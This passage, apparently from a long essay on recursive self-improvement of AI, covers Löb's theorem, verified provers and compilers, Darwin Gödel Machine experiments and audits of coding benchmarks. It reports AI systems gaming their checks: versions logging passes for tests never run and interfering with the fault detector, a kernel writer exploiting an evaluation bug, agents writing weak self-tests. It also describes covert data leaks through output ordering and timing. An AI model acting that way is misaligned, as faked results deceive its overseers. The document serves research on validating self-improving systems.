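No algorithm can do this for every A, so the list cannot exist. A gate that never accepts a non-improvement must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the gate's list to make it complete.

As long as the gate can confirm the result of any run that stops, the only improvements it misses in this example are those where the old version runs for ever and the axioms can't prove that it does. This is a minor loss, since few people would want a machine to start improving itself from a program that never answers. With richer scores, such as being right on every input, the gate may miss more interesting improvements. It can still accept others, and the argument doesn't show that these will run out.

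Stronger axioms would let the gate accept more improvements, though any fixed set of axioms would still leave some out. Adding an axiom that the machine could already prove from its old ones would only save time, so an axiom that made the gate more powerful would need some other justification. Mathematicians who trust a proof system are usually willing to add the axiom that everything it proves is true. A machine cannot use the proof system itself to justify this axiom, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

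### Löb's theorem

Let S be a proof system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can therefore also describe programs and proofs. To show that its proofs of P are reliable, S must prove the statement "if S proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this statement only when it can already prove P.

The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself, much as the troublesome candidate q used its own code. L is the statement "if S proves L, then P". Suppose that S can prove "if S proves P, then P". It can then reason as follows:

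1. If S proves L, then S proves "if S proves L, then P", because that is what L is.
2. If S proves L, then S also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. From steps 1 and 2, if S proves L, then S proves P.
4. By the assumption about P, it follows that if S proves L, then P.
5. Step 4 is L itself, so S has now proved L.
6. S can confirm that it has proved L. With step 4, this gives P.

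Taking P to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If S could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could also prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

### The successor problem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this theorem to machines that build their own successors. It calls an agent "tiling" if the agent will approve successors very like itself, because the design then repeats like tiles.

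Suppose a machine sends out the firm's vans, and some bridges are too weak for them. The machine uses a route only after proving in S that the route is safe. It wants to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, and the obvious argument in favour is:

1. The new version will use a route only if it has proved in S that the route is safe.
2. Whatever the new version proves in S is true.
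3. Therefore every route it uses will be safe.

The machine can establish the first step by examining the new version's code. For the second step, it must prove, for every route, that if S proves the route is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that every route is safe, including one over a bridge that would collapse. So if S is sound, the machine cannot complete the argument. Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with limited memory and time.

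The machine could instead check each route the new version would use, but it would have to work out those routes in advance, and then it would hardly need a new version. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the resulting requirement the Vingean Principle, after Vernor Vinge. An agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular decisions it can't predict, so it must rely on general facts about how the successor decides.

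This also weakens Schmidhuber's claim that one proof can cover all later rewrites. A Gödel machine can still prove particular facts about a rewrite, such as how many steps it saves. But it cannot prove in general that if it later proves a rewrite good in the same system, the rewrite will be good.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let S₁ be S₀ with the extra axiom that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same axiom about S₁, and so on. A machine that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, which can approve one that uses S₉₈. After a hundred replacements the machine reaches S₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Each successor can also prove slightly less than the machine it replaces, even though the purpose was to improve.

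Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes an infinite sequence of systems in which each system can trust the next, so the machine never runs out of successors it can approve. But as a commenter on the draft points out, each system can still prove some theorems that the next one can't.

A machine can also assign probabilities to statements instead of requiring certainty. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to such reasoning, but other problems remain. In the same discussion, one participant reports an algorithm whose beliefs about its own probabilities are almost accurate. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Nobody in the discussion had an algorithm that was both accurate about itself in this way and certain of that accuracy.

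Demski and colleagues give some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest case, an agent picks a complete policy, which fixes its action in every situation. They assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

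An agent that decides about one situation at a time is more realistic, but it may have good reason to change itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability p that its other choice is red, it expects 5p dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − p) dollars from pressing green, so red looks better when p is above two thirds. This agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green every time.

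Demski and colleagues first exclude such traps by assumption. They acknowledge that the agent then trusts itself because of a bold and unjustified assumption that its decisions are good, and they call their results sketches. The results are also about stability rather than improvement. In their model, a rewrite only forces particular actions in particular situations, so the model can't represent a successor that finds better answers by thinking faster.

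It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. One sceptic in the discussion of the draft doubted that an AI system would need to prove its changes safe, since nearly every form of learning is a kind of self-modification. Another pointed out that evolution produced humans, who seem able to cope with such problems. The reply was that evolution didn't need extremely high reliability, whereas a machine might have to keep the same goal through a very large number of changes. A participant who defended the paper said it was meant to state one problem precisely and start work on it, not to predict that the problem would block AI.

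A self-improving program does need to be reliable over many changes, because small risks can add up, as they do when a gate relies on tests. But doubt about a fixed proof system S does not add up, because if S is sound, it is sound for every version that uses it. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that S is unsound takes that risk only once, however many versions follow. People can therefore reasonably trust S from outside even though S cannot prove its own soundness.

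### Milawa, a theorem prover extended in stages

Some working systems already depend on this kind of outside trust. Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas, completed in 2009. It starts with a small proof checker, A, that accepts only very simple steps. Proofs made of such steps can be extremely long, so the next checker, B, accepts larger ones. Before the system uses B, A must check a proof that B accepts only formulas that A would also accept. B then checks a similar proof about C, and so on. The last program in the series is a full theorem prover, which can search for proofs by itself.

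Davis used this last program to find the proofs that the earlier stages were sound, including proofs in a format that A could check. Where a proof came from doesn't matter once a trusted checker has accepted it, so this isn't circular. J Strother Moore explains in *Milawa* that for every formula the large prover reports as proved, there exists a proof that the small checker would accept. The prover doesn't have to write out that proof, which might be too long to store.

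Milawa avoids Löb's obstacle because A has to prove only that B accepts nothing A would reject, not that A's own proofs are true. In the van example, the old version could show that a faster successor would use only routes the old version could also have proved safe. People who trusted the old version would then have as much reason to trust its successor.

The drawback is that no later stage can prove anything that A could not prove in principle. Milawa's stages improve in speed and convenience, which matters because a prover that needs one step where A needs a million can reach results that A would never reach in practice. Davis designed the stages himself, so Milawa shows how a checker can approve its successors but not how a machine might invent them.

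People still need a reason to trust A. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) provides one, using a different proof assistant, HOL4. Davis and Myreen proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of its central program follow that logic. They then combined these results with earlier proofs about the machine code that runs the program. *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* (Myreen and Davis) describes this code, which is 7,500 lines long and could work through 4 gigabytes of Milawa's proofs. The combined theorem is that Milawa, when it runs on this code, never reports a false statement as proved. As Gödel's result requires, the proof uses assumptions that go beyond Milawa's own logic.

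### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers offer another example, because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. CompCert can't compile itself, since it translates C and is written mostly in Rocq's own language. In 2014, Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML. They ran it on its own source code inside HOL4 and obtained machine code together with a proof that the code behaves as the compiler should.

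Adam Chlipala, who works on verified software, wants to extend this to a compiler that keeps improving itself. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) starts with a compiler C₀ and a proof that every program it produces behaves like the source code it was given. Since a compiler is also a program, C₀ can translate the compiler's own source code into a new compiler, C₁. The proof guarantees that C₁ behaves as that source code requires, so C₁ is correct too and can produce C₂. Each correct version produces another correct version, so by induction every later version is correct, and nobody has to write a new proof for each one.

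But repeating the process won't keep improving a compiler that always makes the same choices. C₁ and C₂ will be identical, because C₀ and C₁ both follow the same source code. Chlipala therefore proposes a compiler that searches many possible translations, using many processors at once. A faster version could examine more translations in the same time, and so might find an even faster translation of itself. Anyone who adds a new search method to the source code, however, must prove the changed code correct before the induction can start again.

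Chlipala presents this as a challenge for researchers, not as something he has built. He warns of two ways a correct compiler could still do harm. One is *nondeterminism*, where a specification allows several results and leaves the choice to the program. For example, an email server might be allowed to list a user's messages in any order. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode any four-letter word, so the server could use the order to reveal something from another person's inbox and still meet its specification. A compiler needs much more freedom, because its purpose is to choose among many correct translations. If several customers share one compiler, its choices for one customer could reveal another's source code.

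His other warning concerns *side channels*, through which a program reveals information without putting it in its output. The server might always list the messages in the same order but take longer when the boss has received a particular email. Even if the total time is the same, someone running another program on the same computer might learn something from when the server writes to memory. Self-improvement could create new leaks of this kind. A change to a compiler that makes compiled programs faster by skipping unnecessary work may also make their running time depend on a secret. The induction preserves only what the original theorem covers, so it would not rule out the leak.

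Chlipala suggests that people define a range of safe behaviours, each of which fully determines what the program will do, and let the program choose one of them without using any secrets. The program can then surprise people only once, when it makes that choice. This leaves it some freedom to find better methods, but somebody still has to know what to exclude from the range.

The starting compiler must also be trustworthy. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that a compiler can add a backdoor to other programs and to every later version of itself without leaving a trace in any source code.

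### When the specification must change

Milawa and CakeML succeed because the specification stays fixed while the program changes. Each of Milawa's provers may accept only what the first checker would accept. Each program that CakeML produces must behave like its source code, a requirement that Chlipala's compiler would also rely on. People can examine such a specification once and then rely on proofs that each new version meets it.

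A program can improve a great deal under a fixed specification. In factoring, for example, the factors must always multiply to give the original number, however good the method of finding them becomes. A machine that improved only at tasks like this could replace its solver, and even its checker, without needing a new specification.

Suppose the delivery firm specifies that its planner should minimise total distance, then realises that it cares more about its drivers' hours. On a typical morning, the old planner's routes take 400 kilometres and 12 hours, while a new planner's take 430 kilometres and 10 hours. The new planner is worse under the old specification. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted only kilometres would have no reason to adopt the new goal, and could probably prove that doing so would lower its utility. The rule that protects its goals from corruption would also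 stop it from correcting the firm's original mistake.

A change to a specification is easier to check if it only adds requirements. If the firm adds a limit of eight hours per driver and keeps every old requirement, any program that meets the new specification also meets the old one. A gate can prove this, which establishes that the change keeps every earlier guarantee. People could deal with Chlipala's warnings in the same way, by adding a rule about timing once somebody has noticed a leak. But the proof can't show that eight hours is the right limit, or that people wouldn't prefer to relax an old requirement. Those are facts about what people want, which the machine can learn only from outside.

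The designers could try to write a specification general enough that it never has to change, such as one requiring whatever the firm's managers would approve after careful thought. The machine could then switch from kilometres to hours without changing its ultimate goal. But proving that a new version met this specification would require axioms about the managers' judgment, which nobody knows how to write. If the machine used their actual approval instead, that would be a proxy, and the machine could raise its score by misleading them.

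## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite themselves

Since 2025, several research groups have built AI systems that rewrite their own code. Nearly all of them use tests to decide which changes to keep, because nobody knows how to prove that a typical change will help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with scores on programming tasks. Their machine is a *coding agent*, a language model combined with software, called the *scaffold*, that lets it read, edit and run code. The machine rewrites the scaffold but not the language model.

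It starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any version can become a parent.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to another 140.
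4. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

The only strict gate is therefore a check that the new version still works. The score affects how often a version becomes a parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench, which has flaws, tests whether agents can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The second gain is nearly a third smaller, as one would expect when the highest of many scores is partly luck.

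Most of the useful changes were ones a human programmer might have made. They let the machine replace a few lines instead of a whole file, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, and take account of earlier attempts.

In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, instead of each version changing itself, and progress soon slowed. In another, the machine kept no archive and always built on its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both and ended the lineage that led to the best agent. The archive gives the machine a form of rollback, so it can accept changes that look harmful and still return to earlier versions.

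The improved scaffold also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score.

People still chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for the archive, and the system could change neither. Zhang and colleagues assume that as an agent gets better at programming tasks, it also gets better at improving itself, since rewriting its scaffold is a programming task. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

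The machine sometimes raised its score without doing the task. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the machine, reports that some versions recorded passing results for tests they had never run, and later relied on those records. The researchers then rewarded the machine for correcting this fault. Many versions did, but some interfered with the method of detecting it, despite instructions not to. The researchers noticed this interference because the archive preserves every change.

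### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

A change may be useful mainly because of what later versions build on it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a version by the results of all its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better scores than earlier methods in less computing time. One of the machine's agents, evolved with GPT-5 mini and then run on GPT-5, matched the best officially checked scores of human-designed agents on a set of tasks called SWE-bench Lite.

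*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence for each change. In the earlier machines, an agent usually responded to one failed task. A Mendel agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel and Huxley machines both started at 68.3 per cent. The Mendel machine reached 78.3 per cent and the Huxley machine 73.3 per cent, a difference of three tasks, which luck could easily produce. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8 per cent, and the Mendel machine reached 93.2 per cent and the Huxley machine 77.9 per cent.

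According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), an agent called SICA raised its score on a random set of SWE-bench tasks from 17 to 53 per cent. Another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

Surprisingly, one successor doesn't try its new versions on any tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call it ELITE. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and writes each into a separate copy. It then compares the copies and combines the changes that seem to fit together. Automatic checks reject a version that won't run or lacks a required part, but they don't measure how well it solves problems. Ren and colleagues tested the agents after the process had finished, all with the same language model:

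| Method | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, but keeping the best-scoring copy | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

The Darwin and Huxley machines used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, so their scores in that column are probably too high. They gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The method in the fifth row used a test on 30 of the Pro tasks to choose which of the seven copies to keep, and it also did best on the benchmark it used for selection.

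This conflicts with the wide transfer that Zhang and colleagues reported. Their original agent was much weaker, so it may have had more basic improvements left to find. The conflict is also smaller with a second language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, with which the Huxley machine gained 8 points on Polyglot. Some of these comparisons, including the fifth row, come from a single run.

ELITE weakens Arbon's first premise, that a machine can find better versions only by testing them. A language model has learned from much human code what good software looks like, so it can often tell by reading a change that it is likely to help. But this judgment is far from perfect. In one run, five accepted updates raised the score from 60 to 86.7 per cent, but the score fell twice along the way. ELITE could not detect these drops, and the researchers knew it had improved overall only because they tested it afterwards.

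Tests that never change can also limit how much a machine improves. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that long searches stalled once the leading candidates scored about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator improve too, but only at checkpoints. A new evaluator must judge a fixed set of examples with known answers better than the old one does, with an allowance for chance. The machine then deletes the old evaluator's scores because they are based on an outdated standard.

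Iacob and colleagues used this machine to evolve an AI writer of scientific papers. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 39 per cent of its papers, compared with 22 per cent for a writer that had evolved under a fixed evaluator at similar cost. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the first writer ranged from 2 to 81 per cent, so it is unclear how good its papers were. On mathematical proofs, the best version scored an average of 4.33 out of 7, slightly above the 4.07 of a system designed by people, but it wrote fewer complete proofs. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers limit what the evaluator can learn to measure.

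### AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Wei cites, works on problems where a program can score every candidate. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Gemini language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores the edited programs. The best programs then serve as examples for the next proposals.

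Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported AlphaEvolve's results in 2025. Its new rule for assigning work to computers recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The researchers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969. Anyone can confirm this result by expanding the formulas.

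These gains did not require a judge more intelligent than the system, but someone first had to write the evaluator. The feedback into AI itself is also weak. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so training Gemini faster may eventually help to produce a better AlphaEvolve, but halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

An evaluator can also be wrong when the right answers are available. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported kernels that were 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Its evaluation timed each kernel and compared the output with that of the standard version. Outside programmers reran some of the kernels and could not reproduce the gains. One kernel, reported to be 150 times as fast as the original, was slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that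 the system had exploited a memory-handling fault in the evaluation, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct output.

The test oracle was adequate in this case, but the code that applied it was not. A search that keeps the fastest candidates will favour any that pass without doing the full computation, so a fault in the testing code can dominate the results even if few candidates exploit it. The outside programmers only had to run the kernels again to discover the mistake, and did not need to be better at writing kernels than the AI CUDA Engineer.

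### Agents that write their own tests

In most of these experiments, people supplied the scores. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that could rewrite their tests as well as their code. Each agent started with a simple policy (a program that plays an Atari game) and some tests of it. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the code and the test results, then submitted a new policy and new tests. A separate evaluation, which the agent never saw, measured how well each policy really played.

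Seven models played five games each. All 35 final policies scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than a player who moved at random. In Pong, six of the seven models finished at −21, the worst possible score, which means losing every point. One of them was GPT-5.5, whose policy scored 1.00 on its own tests. A random player averages −20.7, so these six agents had found nothing useful, and their tests did not detect this.

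Other agents found good policies and then lost them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, one agent's policy reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1, and finished at 12.2. Throughout, the agent's own tests almost always passed.

Guo and colleagues first tried stricter rules for the tests. One rule prevented the agent from weakening its tests in obvious ways. Another required each new policy to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models tested did worse than with no rule. An agent can still add harder tests that cover the wrong situations, and a policy can beat a trivial opponent while playing worse than its predecessor.

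They then added a hidden audit, which people had fixed in advance. It plays the old and new policies in games that the agent never sees, and compares their average scores, b and c. It accepts the new policy if

c ≥ b − δ,

where δ is a small allowance for luck that grows with the size of b. If the new policy falls short, the system restores both the old policy and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected its proposal.

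The next table gives the average final scores in Breakout. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst of three runs. A random player scores 1.7 and a human 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Gate that uses the agent's own tests | Hidden audit | Audit that reveals its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
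| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Every model did better with the hidden audit than with no protection. Revealing the audit's scores to the agents never improved the average and often lowered it, perhaps because the agents began to optimize for them. In three other games, the audit improved nine of twelve results and left two unchanged. GPT-5.5's score in Pong rose from −21 to −6, but two other models stayed at −21. An audit can protect a good policy only after an agent has found one.

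Three runs are very few, and many of the ranges overlap. With the hidden audit, Doubao's best and worst runs were 52 points apart. The agents in this table also made different numbers of proposals. When Guo and colleagues gave four of the models an equal number, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The agent's own tests therefore provided about four fifths of the hidden audit's benefit, as long as the system could reject a proposal and restore the previous version. This suggests that rollback matters more than the paper's title implies, and that the hidden audit adds a smaller improvement.

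The hidden evaluation also changed the games in ways the agents could not observe, such as sometimes repeating the player's last action. Some policies may have worked under the conditions the agents knew and failed only under the new ones. That is still a failure of validation, but people who write tests make the same mistake when they don't know how customers will use a program.

The audit also made mistakes. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the worse policy stayed in place.

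### A limit on self-made evidence

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any one result, or group of results, has in the two cases.

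Suppose an agent's tests all pass for 98 per cent of harmless changes and 95 per cent of harmful ones, and the gate uses only that result to accept or reject a change. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.03, so the gate's two error rates must add up to at least 97 per cent. A gate that accepts a change whenever all the tests pass will reject 2 per cent of the harmless changes and accept 95 per cent of the harmful ones.

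The gate accepts harmless changes with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Because acceptance depends only on the evidence, these probabilities can differ by at most TV. Therefore 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the formula.

Evidence that an agent produces itself can still be useful. If an agent claims to have factored a number, it can multiply the factors, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. TV is then 1, and the limit disappears. The same formula applies to outside evidence, so an independent audit helps only if it distinguishes good changes from bad ones better than the agent's tests do.

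### Models that judge their own answers

A language model can also act as the gate by choosing among its own answers. Jain measured how well this works in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, using 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model produced eight answers to every problem and then picked one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7 per cent) but picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9 per cent).

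Jain reports that this model recovered 36 per cent of the possible gain from having eight attempts. This implies that a random attempt would be right on about 35 per cent of the problems. The model's judgment was therefore better than chance, but much worse than an answer key.

A stronger model from another company improved the choice by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. These changes amount to three and two problems out of 86. They seem to support Arbon's view that a judge must be at least as intelligent as whatever it judges, but they are too small to establish a rule. Jain also concludes that the gap widens as models become more capable, but he compared only two families of models.

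Other results are more encouraging. In "Sample, Scrutinize and Scale" (2025), Eric Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers to each question and check each one repeatedly. With enough answers and checks, it scored higher on popular reasoning benchmarks than OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning. The Darwin Gödel Machine also improved partly by having a language model choose among several attempts. Iacob and colleagues found that an AI reviewer helped even in programming, where ordinary tests were available. With the reviewer, their search reached a higher success rate than the best earlier method and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes.

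These findings don't contradict Jain's. Like other imperfect gates, a judge can help a system improve even if it misses many right answers.

### Faster search and wider permission

A machine's score can rise because it finds acceptable changes more quickly, or because its gate now accepts changes it used to forbid. Lu separates these effects in a small experiment that uses no AI model.

The programs in this experiment take eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Four steps combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine the results, and a last step produces the output. Each step is AND, OR or XOR (which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). All seven steps start as AND, and an agent must change them until the program matches a hidden table of correct outputs. There are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible programs, each with a different table.

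One search method submits the programs in a fixed order until an exact checker accepts one, which takes 1,094 checks on average. Another method records every input on which the checker found a mistake and skips any program that would make the same mistake again. It needs 10.4 checks on average. Both methods eventually solve all 2,187 problems, so feedback speeds up the search without changing what it can find. The second method still has to examine the programs it skips, so total work falls by much less than the number of checks.

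If the agent may change only the four steps that combine the original inputs, it can produce 81 different tables. These don't include the table with an output of 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. For the input 11110000, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into 0, so the last four inputs always combine to 0, and the final step, which is still AND, returns 0. No search method can overcome this, but a solution becomes possible if the agent may change every step.

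The extra permission also makes the search harder. The average number of checks needed rises from 41 to 1,094 for the first method and from 5.6 to 10.4 for the second. These are tiny programs with perfect feedback, so the numbers are weak evidence about real software. But the distinction also applies to the larger experiments. The tests in SWE-bench would have accepted the same solutions throughout the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, while the machine became better at producing them. This could raise its score a long way, but only up to the limit set by which solutions the tests accept.

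### Who validates the improvement

Most researchers have built these loops where work is easy to check. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 systems and found that 69 per cent relied on something a machine can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 loops, 53 were in fields where people can judge work by running tests or simulations, or by reproducing a published result.

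Tan and colleagues also compared fields by how well models answer examination questions. Models do about as well in economics, law, history, philosophy and medical decision-making as in many fields that have self-improvement loops, but the study counted only one loop across these five fields, for a narrow legal task. How easily results can be checked predicted the number of loops in a field better than how much the models knew about it. Researchers may simply prefer problems that are easy to score, so this doesn't show that self-improvement would fail in fields with few or no loops.

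*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what each system improves and by who or what validates the improvement. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, changes are evaluated by an automatic signal, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system creates, validates and applies changes without human review.

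Nearly all the papers belong to the middle group, where people audit an automatic signal. Closed loops are rare for every kind of improvement. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential closed loops are those in which a system rewrites its own evaluator. They also find that self-improvement has worked best with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof, and worst when a model relies only on its own evaluation. Earlier studies had found that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Almost every new system in the survey that revises its own answers uses an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

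The survey has limits. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test their claims. Much of the sorting relied on keyword rules, and one person made the corrections. The survey also covers only published work, and Chen and colleagues point out that this excludes much of the work inside the leading AI companies, which have the most advanced systems.

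## How AI developers judge whether a new model is better

The leading AI companies compare their models mainly on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. If weak validation is already slowing AI development, the signs should appear in these benchmarks, because a company that can't trust its scores can't easily tell which changes to keep. In 2026, audits found serious faults in several of the best-known benchmarks.

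### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. As in the original SWE-bench, hidden tests check that the model's fix works and does not break code that worked before.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

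In 49 of these tasks, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem report never mentions, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one, the project's developers had fixed three problems at once, and the benchmark described only one of them to the model but tested all three.

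Barr and colleagues would call these tests incomplete oracles, because they reject some correct behaviour. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best models already scored so close to this that getting better at programming would barely have raised their scores.

Scores could also rise because models remember answers from their training, since the tasks come from public code that developers also use to train them. Every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an unstated parameter, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the total rise in the best score over the previous six months. Memory alone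 could therefore produce a rise of that size, although this doesn't show that it caused this one.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, had found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and a separate review by software engineers had found 249 (34.1 per cent). Some tests were again too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

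By these figures, the leading model passed many of the broken tasks. Its score of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, and the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56. It may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or submitted an incomplete repair that the tests accepted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

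Ren and colleagues used both benchmarks to measure their self-rewriting agent, ELITE, so its scores are subject to the same faults. An agent that kept whichever version passed more of these tests would partly be selecting for memorization and lucky guesses.

### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

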